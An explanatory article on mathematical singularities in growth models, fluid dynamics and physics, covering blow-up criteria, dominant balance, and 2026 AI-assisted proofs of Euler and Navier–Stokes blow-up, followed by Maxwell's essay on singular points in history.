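# The singularity: a mathematical idea and its use as an analogy for technological change

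## What a singularity in a model is, and how neglected terms take over

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a mathematical object is undefined or stops behaving smoothly, for example by becoming infinite. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. MathWorld's *Singularity* describes a singularity more generally as a point at which an equation or a surface "blows up or becomes degenerate". Since the nineteenth century, writers have borrowed the idea for moments when existing models seem to stop describing human history. Since the 1980s, they have mostly used it for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. They call this supposed event the technological singularity, a future point at which technology, usually superhuman AI, changes life beyond what earlier people could foresee.

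A quantity in a model can become infinite, though hardly anyone expects this of a real population, economy or computer. Very simple equations for growth help explain what the infinity means and why anyone would apply the idea to history. A reader can check much of the explanation by working through one example with a pocket calculator.

### Growth that becomes infinite on a definite date

A growth equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes, based on its current size. Let x be the quantity, t the time and dx/dt the speed. The most familiar case is dx/dt = x, where speed is proportional to size, as when twice as many rabbits have twice as many births a month. This is exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays constant. Starting from x = 1, x reaches about 2.7 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10. It becomes very large, but it is finite at any given time.

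Now suppose x grows at a speed equal to its square, dx/dt = x². The percentage growth rate then rises in proportion to x instead of staying constant. This is an example of hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the quantity itself. Starting again from x = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which gives 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero. A solution that grows past every finite value as t approaches some finite time has a finite-time singularity, or blow-up, and that time is called the critical time, t*.

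Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, work through a version that needs no calculus. A population of two grows at 2% a year, which doubles it in 34.65 years. Suppose the growth rate then doubles whenever the population does. At 4% the next doubling takes 17.33 years, at 8% the one after that takes 8.66, and the population reaches 1,024 after 69.16 years. Because each wait is half the last, even infinitely many of them add up to only twice the first, or 69.3 years. At a steady 2% the population would by then have reached eight. (If the growth rate climbs continuously, without waiting for each doubling, the critical time comes forward to year 50.)

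Hyperbolic growth is easy to miss while it is happening. Sornette and Cauwels plot a hyperbolic curve against an exponential one and show that the hyperbolic curve has the gentler slope for most of its course and pulls ahead only near the end. Their market example is the price of Bitcoin up to its fall in late November 2013. An exponential curve fitted to that rise has an average growth rate of almost 700% a year, which is much too high for most of the period and too low for the last stretch.

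Which growth rules blow up? Call the rule f(x), so that dx/dt = f(x), and suppose f is always positive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build their successors, gives the reasoning in a few lines. At speed f(x), a small climb dx takes a time dx/f(x). Add up these times from the starting value x₀ all the way to infinity, and the total is the critical time:

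t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, x becomes infinite at t*; otherwise x never becomes infinite. W. F. Osgood established this in 1898, as *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) recounts. Ichida (2026) states it as a necessary and sufficient condition in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*.

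For f(x) = x the integral grows like a logarithm, without limit, so exponential growth never blows up. For f(x) = x² it equals 1/x₀, so the growth does blow up. Even x to the power 1.001 blows up, though starting from x = 1 it takes 1,000 units of time where x² takes one. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two checks. Blow-up requires f(x)/x to grow without bound, and it is certain if f(x) grows at least as fast as x raised to some power greater than 1. A narrow class of rules meets the first condition but not the second, and some of them give growth that outruns every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

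In the equation dx/dt = x², the critical time 1/x₀ depends on the starting value. The blow-up comes at t = 1 if x starts at 1, at t = 0.5 if it starts at 2, and at t = 2 if it starts at 0.5. Mathematicians call such a singularity "movable", and Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also use the word "spontaneous". In dx/dt = x/(1 − t), by contrast, the division by zero at t = 1 is visible in the equation, and every positive starting value leads to a blow-up at that time. A forecaster can date a movable singularity only by measuring the quantity, and for dx/dt = x² an error of 5% in the measured value shifts the remaining time by about 5%.

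### A small term left out

Every model of a real quantity leaves things out, usually because they are small under the conditions for which somebody built it. Suppose the true rule for some population is

dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³

where the last term stands for something like crowding, and suppose a modeller who only ever saw small values of x dropped it. At x = 10 this neglected term is 1% of x², and dropping it looks like common sense. At x = 500 it is half of x². Call the rule with x² alone the short model, and the rule with both terms the full model.

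At t = 1, where the short model is infinite, the full model gives about 184. It reaches 500 near t = 1.005 and then levels off at 1,000, where x² and 0.001x³ are equal and growth stops.

Two variations on the full model are useful for comparison. In the first, the neglected term has the opposite sign, as it would if crowding helped growth. In the second, the rule is x²/(1 + 0.001x). For small x, this rule is almost identical to the full model (at x = 10 the two speeds differ by about one part in ten thousand), but it limits the percentage growth rate without limiting x.

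| Time t | x² | x² − 0.001x³ | x² + 0.001x³ | x²/(1 + 0.001x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 9.78 | 10.24 | 9.78 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70 | 206 | 70 |
| 1 | infinite | 184 | infinite since t = 0.993 | 190 |
| 1.01 | no value | 984 | no value | about 23,000 |

With all its terms on one side, the full model is dx/dt − x² + 0.001x³ = 0. Applied mathematicians call the two or more terms that are largest in a given range, and nearly cancel there, the dominant balance, and one can ignore the rest. At x = 10, the three terms are 99, −100 and 1. The growth speed balances x², and the short model is a good one. At x = 990, they are 9,801, −980,100 and 970,299. Now x² balances the neglected term, and the growth speed is the small difference between them. The balance changes around x = 500, where the terms are 125,000, −250,000 and 125,000, and the neglected term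 equals the growth speed. A crossover is a range like this, in which a neglected term becomes as large as the terms kept and the dominant balance changes.

Here one can find the crossover by inspection, but in other models inspection can be badly wrong. *Multiple scales and matched asymptotic expansions for the discrete logistic equation* (2016) treats a population model that advances in steps, with a small parameter ε. The balance changes when the variable reaches a size of order 1/√ε, but a naive inspection of the equation suggests order 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, these are roughly 30 and roughly 1,000. A systematic procedure for finding dominant balances exists to avoid such errors.

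The infinity in the short model shows that the model fails, and that it has failed by t = 1 at the latest. It doesn't show what takes over. The replacements in the table are all reasonable equations, but one stops at 1,000, one grows exponentially forever, and one becomes infinite even earlier. In that last model, the x³ term dominates close to the critical time t*, so x rises in proportion to 1/√(t* − t), rather than 1/(t* − t) as in the short model.

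The astrophysicist Piet Hut draws this conclusion from the history of physics. When physicists first understood that an atom has a positive nucleus with negative electrons around it, they pictured the electrons as planets. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and fall into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the distance would be zero and the force of attraction infinite. Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, notes that physicists took this as a sign that the planetary picture was wrong, not as a prediction about atoms. They needed decades of work to find quantum theory, which nobody could have deduced from the infinity.

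Johansen and Sornette agree with Hut that singularities are idealisations which do not occur in nature, but they also hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As the neck of water above a droplet thins, the stress on it rises, which thins it faster. The equations reach a finite-time singularity at about the moment the droplet comes off. Likewise, in the worked example, the short model's values for the height of the curve are badly wrong, but its critical time of 1 is within half a percent of 1.005, when the full model passes through its crossover.

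That accuracy depends on which term the modeller dropped. A term in x³ grows faster than x², so it has little effect early on but dominates later. A term in x matters most at the start. In dx/dt = x² − 0.5x, again starting from x = 1, the extra term is initially half the size of x² but becomes negligible by comparison as x grows. The solution still becomes infinite, but at t = 1.39 instead of 1. To prevent a blow-up, a correction has to grow faster than the terms that drive the growth. Ord points out that small changes to the growth rule, such as an added constant or a slight wobble, usually leave a singularity in place unless they bring the growth speed down to zero or below at some point.

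A neglected term can also create a singularity where the short model has none. Ichida, a mathematician at Meiji University, studies equations in which growth depends on an accumulated memory of past values, with older values gradually forgotten. In one example, the growth rate equals that memory raised to a power greater than 1. If forgetting becomes infinitely fast while the strength of the memory stays fixed, the memory term vanishes. This leaves the short model dx/dt = 0, in which x stays constant. With any finite rate of forgetting, however, x becomes infinite in finite time.

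The table's second row also shows that the term that determines whether x levels off, grows exponentially forever or becomes infinite has had almost no effect by t = 0.9, when nine tenths of the time to the short model's blow-up has passed. The four rules give 9.78, 10.00, 10.24 and 9.78. Somebody measuring x with an error of 3% could not tell them apart, and the two that agree to two decimal places would be hard to separate even with a far better measurement.

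### The logistic curve

Restoring a neglected term changes exponential growth in the same way. Adding a small crowding term to dx/dt = x gives dx/dt = x − 0.001x². As before, the extra term is 1% of x at x = 10 and half of it at x = 500, and growth stops at 1,000. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve, which the mathematician Verhulst named. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes that an exponential approximates this curve well while the population is far below its ceiling, and that the early part of an exponential is itself close to a straight line. A short run of early data may therefore fit all three about equally well.

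The exponential and hyperbolic cases differ in timing. The logistic curve reaches 10 at about t = 2.3 and 500 at about t = 6.9, when the pure exponential is at 999. The crowding term therefore grows from 1% to 50% over the last two-thirds of the time the curve takes to reach 500. In the hyperbolic example, the neglected term grows by the same amount, over the same values of x, in only the last tenth of the time. Ord says that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good model at an earlier time than exponential growth, though not necessarily at a lower height on the graph.

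Some populations do follow a logistic curve. Sornette and Cauwels cite the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800, which multiplied quickly and then levelled off as food ran short. In the twentieth century Raymond Pearl and others assumed that the human population must follow such a curve too, and predicted one ceiling after another. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the population passed each one without levelling off.

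One problem with Pearl's method is that the early part of an S-curve does not determine its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows this with a family of curves that grow exponentially at the same rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Four of these curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, are identical up to a value of 0.25, so no amount of data from that stretch could distinguish a ceiling of 0.5 from one of 5. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve gets a definite answer from early data, but that answer depends mostly on the assumption, and the real process may slow down in some other way.

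A ceiling can also move. Johansen and Sornette discuss models in which the number of people the Earth can support rises with the population, because more people bring agriculture, fertilisers and vaccines. If that capacity rises faster than in proportion to the population, the limiting term in Verhulst's logistic equation becomes unimportant, and the equation turns into a hyperbolic one whose solution blows up at a critical time.

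### Singularities caused by the choice of coordinates

Some infinities come only from the coordinates used to describe something. Physicists call these coordinate singularities. For example, all the lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so the pole has no definite longitude, even though the Earth's surface is not unusual there. A different coordinate system moves the problem elsewhere or removes it. Physicists took decades to recognise that the most famous example, at the event horizon of a black hole, was a coordinate singularity.

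In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the solution of Einstein's equations of general relativity that physicists now use to describe a simple black hole. His formula breaks down at the centre and on a sphere around it, whose radius is now called the Schwarzschild radius. *Topology and physics* gives this radius as 3 km for the mass of the Sun. The sphere is the event horizon, and nothing that falls through it returns. At the horizon, one term of the usual formula falls to zero while another becomes infinite.

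Einstein thought that spacetime really broke down there. When the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked him in 1922 what would happen if a body were that compact, Einstein spoke of a "Hadamard catastrophe". Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that the infinity disappears under a change of coordinates, and called the singularity fictitious. Einstein still objected to singularities in a 1935 paper with Nathan Rosen. Norton, in *Einstein against black holes*, quotes its claim that a singularity introduces so much arbitrariness that it "actually nullifies" the theory's laws. Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, traces what looks to a modern student like a beginner's mistake to the way Einstein did mathematics. Einstein treated the formula itself as the solution, so he saw an infinity in the formula as a defect in the solution. Physicists now treat the solution as a geometry, which many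 different formulas can describe.

That geometry is regular at the horizon, where curvature is finite and someone falling through would notice nothing special nearby. Towards the centre, measures of curvature grow without bound, and a falling traveller's path ends after a finite time on the traveller's own clock, with no way to extend it. Changing coordinates does not remove this behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether it marks the limit of the domain in which general relativity applies or should be accepted as a possible feature of the world.

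Growth curves need the same check, since any growing quantity can be measured in more than one way. Ord gives the example of a machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its average time between failures can rise to infinity on a definite date. The percentage of tasks it gets right reaches 100% on that same date, which is unusual but not a mathematical breakdown. Plotting the logarithm of a quantity doesn't remove a singularity, because when the quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

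A change of measure does not settle whether to worry about a singularity. In the short model, dx/dt = x², let x be the number of people per acre. Then y = 1/x is the number of acres per person, and the model becomes dy/dt = −1. Its solution, y = 1 − t, is a straight line that passes through zero at t = 1 without any infinity and continues into negative acres per person. The full model becomes dy/dt = −1 + 0.001/y, and its solution levels off at 0.001 acres per person without reaching zero. The short model fails at the same time in either measure, but the failure is easier to overlook in y, because the line looks normal until the land has run out and there is no division by zero to mark the failure.

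## How mathematicians and physicists resolve singularities, 1904 to 2026

Fluid dynamics long had a model that gave a wrong answer with no obvious sign of failure in its equations. In 1752 the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert published a calculation showing that a frictionless fluid exerts no force on a body moving steadily through it. Bodies moving through air and water do experience drag, but both fluids have so little internal friction, or viscosity, that leaving it out seems reasonable. For air flowing at 10 metres a second past a plate one metre long, an estimate based on the plate's length makes the viscous term in the equations nearly 700,000 times smaller than the main terms.

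The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained the discrepancy in 1904, at a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg. Fluid touching a surface sticks to it, so the speed has to rise from zero at the surface to its full value a short distance away, across what engineers call the boundary layer. The viscous term depends on how sharply the speed changes over distance, so in a thin enough layer it is as large as any other term.

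To estimate the layer's thickness δ, let U be the speed of the stream, L the length of the plate and ν the viscosity. The main terms are about U²/L and the viscous term is about νU/δ². They are equal when δ = √(νL/U), which is 1.2 millimetres for the air in the example. Prandtl therefore used two models. Outside the layer he dropped viscosity, and inside it he kept viscosity but simplified the equations in other ways, because the layer is so thin. He then required the two solutions to agree where they meet. The layer accounts for the friction on the plate. On a ball or a cylinder it also separates from the surface towards the back and leaves a wake, which causes most of the drag.

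### Finding which terms balance

Prandtl had physical reasons for expecting a thin layer. Applied mathematicians have since turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that works without them. One guesses which terms balance, solves the equation with only those terms, and then checks that the dropped terms really are small at the solution. A quadratic equation is enough to show it:

εx² + x − 1 = 0, with ε = 0.01

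Setting ε to zero leaves x − 1 = 0, which has the single root x = 1. The full equation has two roots, at about 0.990 and −100.99. The small term barely changes the root near 1, but the other root doesn't exist without it. Three pairs of terms might balance.

| Terms assumed to balance | Solution | εx² | x | −1 | Is the dropped term small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
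| εx² and x | −100 | 100 | −100 | −1 | Yes |
| εx² and −1 | ±10 | 1 | ±10 | −1 | No, it is the largest |

(Balancing εx² against x also gives x = 0, but there the dropped −1 is the only term left, so that solution fails the check.)

Putting the dropped term back at its estimated size improves each answer. Starting from x = 1, the equation x = 1 − 0.01x² gives 0.99 and then 0.9902. For the other root, dividing the equation by x and rearranging gives x = −100 + 100/x. Starting from −100, this gives −101 and then −100.990. If ε is ten times smaller, this root is near −1,001. As ε shrinks to zero, the root goes to minus infinity, so nobody can find it by starting from the equation without ε and making small corrections.

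The same thing happens in a differential equation that models Prandtl's boundary layer. Let y be the speed at distance x from a wall, with 0.01y″ + y′ = 0, y = 0 at the wall and y = 1 at x = 1. Dropping the first term leaves y′ = 0, so y is constant and cannot meet both boundary conditions. In the full solution, y climbs to 0.95 by x = 0.03 and is almost exactly 1 beyond that. At the wall, y′ is 100 and 0.01y″ is −100, so the dropped term is as large there as the one that was kept.

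Martin Kruskal, a mathematician and plasma physicist at Princeton, named this kind of work "asymptotology" in a 1963 paper. He described it as an art of handling mathematical systems in limiting cases and tried to write down its principles. One of them, maximal balance, is to prefer the limiting cases in which as many terms as possible stay comparable in size. Carl Bender and Steven Orszag made the procedure standard in their 1978 textbook *Advanced Mathematical Methods for Scientists and Engineers*, where students learn it as the method of dominant balance. The final check is easy to skip, but in the table above it is the only step that rules out x = ±10.

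The procedure can only choose among terms in the equation. If the equation were x − 1 = 0, balancing its terms would not produce the root near −101.

### Shock waves

Burgers' equation, named after the Dutch physicist Jan Burgers, is a simplified equation for a gas moving along a line. Here x is position and u is the speed of the gas at that position:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Without viscosity, the right-hand side is zero and each bit of gas keeps its own speed. Where faster gas is behind slower gas, the faster gas catches up and the graph of u against x gets steeper. If s is the downward steepness, differentiating the equation shows that ds/dt = s² for an observer moving with the gas. This is the hyperbolic growth equation again, so a slope that starts with steepness 1 becomes infinitely steep at t = 1. The speed itself never becomes infinite, because if it starts between −1 and 1,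 it stays there. After t = 1, the formula gives three different speeds at the same place, which is impossible for a gas.

Viscosity changes this because its term grows faster than the others as the slope steepens. If the speed drops by Δu over a width w, the steepening term is about Δu²/w and the viscous term about νΔu/w². Halving the width therefore doubles the steepening term and quadruples the viscous term. The two balance in a narrow jump, the shock, whose width in the exact solution is of order 4ν/Δu. With ν = 0.001 and Δu = 2, the width is about 0.002 and the steepness levels off near 500. Viscosity is still negligible away from the jump.

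The shock's speed and the rate at which it destroys energy do not depend on the size of the viscosity ν. The shock moves at the average of the speeds on its two sides. It destroys energy at the rate Δu³/12, which is 2/3 in this example whether ν is 0.001 or a millionth of that, because a smaller viscosity acts on a proportionally steeper slope. If ν is exactly zero, the smooth solution loses no energy. So one can calculate what happens after the singularity with only a rough idea of the neglected term, as long as one knows what kind of term it is.

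John von Neumann, who also spoke of a singularity in human history, and Robert Richtmyer of Los Alamos made practical use of this in 1950. A computer calculates a gas flow at points on a grid, but a real shock in air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, too thin for any grid they could use. They added an artificial viscosity, large enough to spread the shock over a few grid steps. In the Burgers example with grid points 0.01 apart, raising ν from 0.001 to 0.02 widens the shock to about four steps. The viscosity is then 20 times too large, but the shock still travels at the right speed and loses the right amount of energy. Von Neumann and Richtmyer made their artificial viscosity depend on the square of the slope, so that it was strong in the shock and almost absent elsewhere.

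The result depends on which term was neglected. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Kruskal studied a similar equation with dispersion in place of viscosity, so that waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. The profile steepened in the same way at first, but then broke up into a row of separate pulses, which they named solitons, instead of forming a single jump. The equation with neither term gives the same infinite slope whether the neglected term is viscosity or dispersion.

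### When a fluid stops being a continuum

Viscosity was a known term in a known equation. But when a drop pinches off from a tap, the equation itself eventually stops applying, because it treats water as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules.

When a water drop pinches off, a neck 1 millimetre across breaks within a few milliseconds. Surface tension squeezes the neck and the water's inertia resists. With only these two effects, the radius shrinks in proportion to (t* − t)^(2/3), where t* is the moment of breaking. Viscosity becomes important when the radius is about ν²ρ/γ, where ν is the kinematic viscosity, ρ the density and γ the surface tension. This is about 14 nanometres for water but a couple of centimetres for glycerine, which is much more viscous, so viscosity matters in a glycerine drop from the start. In 1993 Jens Eggers found that below this radius the neck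 has a universal shape and thins at a steady rate, in proportion to t* − t. The radius still reaches zero, so viscosity doesn't remove the singularity.

The continuum description fails once a neck of liquid narrows to a radius of a few nanometres, because the random motion of molecules is then no longer a small disturbance. In 2000 Michael Moseler and Uzi Landman published simulations of liquid jets a few nanometres wide that tracked individual molecules. The necks formed two cones meeting at a point, whereas the continuum equations predict a long thread.

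The continuum equations fail around the moment a neck of water breaks, but for most purposes this matters very little. By the two-thirds law, a neck that has narrowed to 14 nanometres breaks in less than a nanosecond. A model without molecules can therefore predict the time of the break to within a nanosecond, milliseconds in advance. Afterwards there are two separate bodies of water, and the continuum equations describe each of them well again.

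### Limits between theories

In *Singular Limits* (2002), the physicist Michael Berry argues that most transitions from one physical theory to another involve this sort of trouble. He begins with a person who bites into an apple and finds a maggot. Finding half a maggot is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, because the person has eaten more of it. By that reasoning, finding no maggot should be worst of all. A limit is singular when, as here, something very small has qualitatively different consequences from nothing. The vanishing root of the quadratic is another example.

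Berry lists four pairs of theories with a singular limit between them. Quantum mechanics leads to classical mechanics when Planck's constant is negligible. The wave theory of light leads to the theory of rays when the wavelength is negligible. The third pair is statistical mechanics and thermodynamics, and the fourth is the mechanics of viscous fluids and the mechanics of frictionless fluids. He thinks the limits must be singular because the theories on either side use such different concepts.

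When two torches of brightness 1 shine on the same wall, the theory of rays adds their brightnesses to give 2. In the wave theory the total is 2 + 2 cos 2φ, where φ depends on the position on the wall. This total varies between 0 and 4, in a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Shortening the wavelength crowds the fringes closer together without making them fainter, so the formula never converges to 2. Averaging over many fringes, as any real eye or detector does, gives 2, but the averaging is an extra idea that appears in neither formula.

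Berry calls this the reassuring side of singular limits, because it explains why an engineer may safely use the older theory. He also sees a creative side, in that new phenomena appear near the limit. His example for fluids is turbulence. In experiments, as the viscosity decreases, turbulent flows keep losing energy at nearly the same rate, much as the shock does. A theory with no viscosity does not predict this for smooth flow.

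In all of Berry's cases physicists have both theories. Often they have only one, and then they tend to take a singularity in it as a sign of a theory they don't yet know. They have several good precedents besides the collapsing atom. For example, classical physics predicts infinite energy for the radiation inside a hot oven, because each of infinitely many frequencies receives an equal share, and quantum theory removes the infinity. But Max Planck found his radiation formula in 1900 mainly by trying to fit measurements rather than to remove the infinity, which physicists began to call a catastrophe only about a decade later.

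Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay is a better example of a theory whose breakdown guided research. Its predictions are finite at any finite energy, but it gives probabilities above 100% for particles colliding at several hundred billion electronvolts. Physicists concluded that the theory had to fail and something new had to appear below that energy. In 1983 experimenters at CERN found the W particle, which has a mass of about 80 billion electronvolts, so the theory fails well below the limit they had set.

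Most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace general relativity at the centre of a black hole, at distances of around 10⁻³⁵ metres. Several candidate theories exist, but no experiment can test them at those distances.

### Blow-up in the equations for fluids

For a long time nobody knew whether the standard equations for fluids have singularities. The Euler equations describe a fluid with constant density and no viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity. The question is whether a fluid that fills all of three-dimensional space and starts in smooth motion with finite energy can stop moving smoothly after a finite time. This can't happen in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the flow around a spinning column of fluid can stretch it, which makes it spin faster. If faster spin causes proportionally faster stretching, the spin grows like the solution of dx/dt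 = x². In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question for Navier–Stokes one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

Mathematicians and AI systems settled most of this in 2026, so accounts from even a year earlier are out of date. The earlier landmark was Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou's 2022 computer-assisted proof that the Euler equations blow up in a cylinder with a solid wall. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) stresses that this is a different question from whether they blow up in open space. By January 2026, researchers using specially trained AI systems had also found many candidate singularities in simpler fluid equations, according to Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026).

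In September Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI models, proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up in open space if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. They extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it, the method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localised ripple of much shorter wavelength. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the motion. The ripple then amplifies a still finer ripple in the same way, and the singularity forms at the end of an infinite series of these steps.

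By October OpenAI had a proof of blow-up for the Euler equation without an external force, which Zheng (2026) sets out in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*. This proof also adds finer and finer layers to a smooth flow. The layers start so small that their infinite sum is still smooth, but the velocity gradients they later produce have no upper limit. The proof gives a time by which the flow must have broken down, but not the exact time or place. Zheng adds that it does not establish whether the blow-up would survive a slight change in the starting flow. In November Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu followed with a proof of the same result that is easier to read, again with heavy use of AI and a check in Lean.

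On 8 September OpenAI proved that a fluid with viscosity can blow up, at least when an external force is allowed. Viscosity makes the problem much harder, and the Burgers shock gave reason to expect that it might prevent blow-up altogether. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, using a model that OpenAI had not released, and that the proof also passed a check in Lean. Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gives a shorter version. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but its speed goes to infinity at one point at t = 1. The force is smooth throughout and fades to zero at that point and time.

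Some specialists objected to OpenAI's use of a force. The official statement of the prize problem permits one, but most researchers had been trying to do without it. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not" settled. Three mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force. Lei and Ren show that it can work with an arbitrarily weak force if the fluid starts in motion. The limit of zero force is therefore singular, in Berry's sense, for this method.

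On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof, by another route, of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The repetition resembles the earlier example of a population whose every doubling took half as long as the last. Their Lean proof assumes that a suitable numerical flow exists, and a separate calculation has to supply that flow. Faisal (2026) reported a day later in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released this calculation.

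Three days after OpenAI's proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it called the process for awarding the prize "deliberately unhurried".

Dominant balance helps to explain why viscosity stops the Burgers shock but not the unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up. In the shock, the speed stays bounded as the width shrinks, so the viscous term eventually outgrows the steepening term. In the Navier–Stokes blow-up, the width shrinks in proportion to √(t* − t) while the speed grows in proportion to 1/√(t* − t). Both terms then grow at the same rate, so viscosity never dominates. The energy in the region is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, so it falls towards zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

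No real fluid will reach an infinite speed. If the speed times the width of the region is about equal to the viscosity, water in such a flow would reach the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres a second, when the region was less than a nanometre across. The equations assume constant density, which fails near the speed of sound, and a continuous fluid, which fails in a region only a few molecules wide.

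## Maxwell, Henry Adams and von Neumann on singular points in history, 1873 to 1958

The writers who first applied the idea of a singular point to human affairs had to guess what lay beyond it, because they couldn't observe the future as physicists can observe a fluid when its equation fails. They also didn't all mean the same thing by a singular point, and one of the earliest wasn't thinking of infinity.

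### Maxwell's rock on the mountainside

On 11 February 1873 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had brought electricity, magnetism and light into one theory, gave a talk to the Eranus, a Cambridge discussion club. In his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, he asked whether the progress of physics supports the belief that prior causes fix everything people do. The essay first appeared in 1882, after his death, in *Last Essays at Cambridge*, a chapter of Lewis Campbell and William Garnett's biography of him.

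Many Victorians worried about whether science left room for free will. *The Pointsman* (Stanley 2008) recounts that the conservation of energy had made the human body look like a machine that runs on food. The historian Henry Buckle claimed that he could predict what a man would do if he had complete knowledge of the man's disposition and circumstances. Maxwell, a devout evangelical Christian, accepted the physics but wanted to keep free will. In a letter of 1862 he compared the soul to a railway pointsman, who decides which line a train takes while the rails bear the thrust.

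In the 1873 essay, Maxwell looked for places in nature where such a slight influence could matter. He began with two axioms that people tend to confuse. The first is that the same causes always produce the same effects, which he thought true but nearly useless, because exactly the same circumstances never recur. The second is that similar causes produce similar effects, which science depends on but which is false in some places.

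Maxwell called a state stable if an infinitely small change in it makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. Someone who knows an unstable state only approximately can't predict what will follow.

His best-known example is a rock loosened by frost and balanced on "a singular point of the mountain-side". Suppose the rock's distance x from perfect balance grows by the rule dx/dt = x. If the rock starts a millionth of a unit to the right or left, it is a whole unit away on the same side at t = 13.8. A surveyor who can't measure millionths of a unit can't predict which valley the rock will end up in.

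Maxwell also gave as examples the spark that sets a forest alight, the spore that blights the potatoes and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case the system stores energy that it can't release until it reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to reach it may be tiny and bears no fixed proportion to the energy released. Maxwell held that every being above a certain rank has such singular points, and that the higher the rank, the more there are. He thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of these points when they occur.

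Maxwell argued that human behavior can still be predicted in many cases, because singular points are isolated and form "no appreciable fraction" of the course of a life. Statistics can predict the behavior of people of no particular character, especially in crowds, and someone of settled character will usually act in keeping with it.

This is the weakest part of the essay. Maxwell had said a few pages earlier that cases of instability multiply "in an exceedingly rapid manner" as the number of variables increases, and a society has a great many variables. Later mathematics also counted against him. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of a heated fluid with only three variables, in which almost every state is unstable in the practical sense that small errors keep growing. Brian Hunt and James Yorke, specialists in such systems, drew attention to Maxwell's essay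 in "Maxwell on Chaos" in 1993. Averages can remain predictable in such a system, as the climate is more predictable than the weather, but an average over many quiet years would have been little help in predicting the outbreak of war in 1914.

Maxwell's singular points differ from blow-up in three ways. The rock's distance from balance grows only exponentially, so it has no critical time. A forecaster can list the possible outcomes in advance, since the rock will roll into one of two valleys. Better measurement also always extends the prediction horizon, the time beyond which an observer's models give no reliable forecast. For the rock, cutting the error from a millionth to a billionth moves the horizon from 13.8 to 20.7. In the short model dx/dt = x², better data can't get a forecaster past the critical time, because the equation is missing a term.

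Small causes also have large effects near a blow-up, as they do for the rock. If one population in the short model starts at 1 and another at 1.01, they reach 10 and 11.1 when t = 0.9, and 100 and 10,100 when t = 0.99. In both cases, the outcome depends on something the modeller had good reason to ignore, either a push too small to measure (the rock) or a term too small to notice (the short model).

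In 1879 Maxwell described a stranger possibility in a letter to the scientist Francis Galton. The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had pointed out that some equations of motion do not determine the motion. A simple example is dx/dt = 2√x, starting from x = 0. One solution stays at zero forever. Another stays at zero until some time c, which can be any time, and then follows x = (t − c)². The integral that tests for blow-up, ∫dx/f(x), equals 1 for this equation when taken from 0 to 1, so x can leave zero and reach 1 in one unit of time. For dx/dt = x the same integral is infinite, so a quantity that starts at exactly zero stays there.

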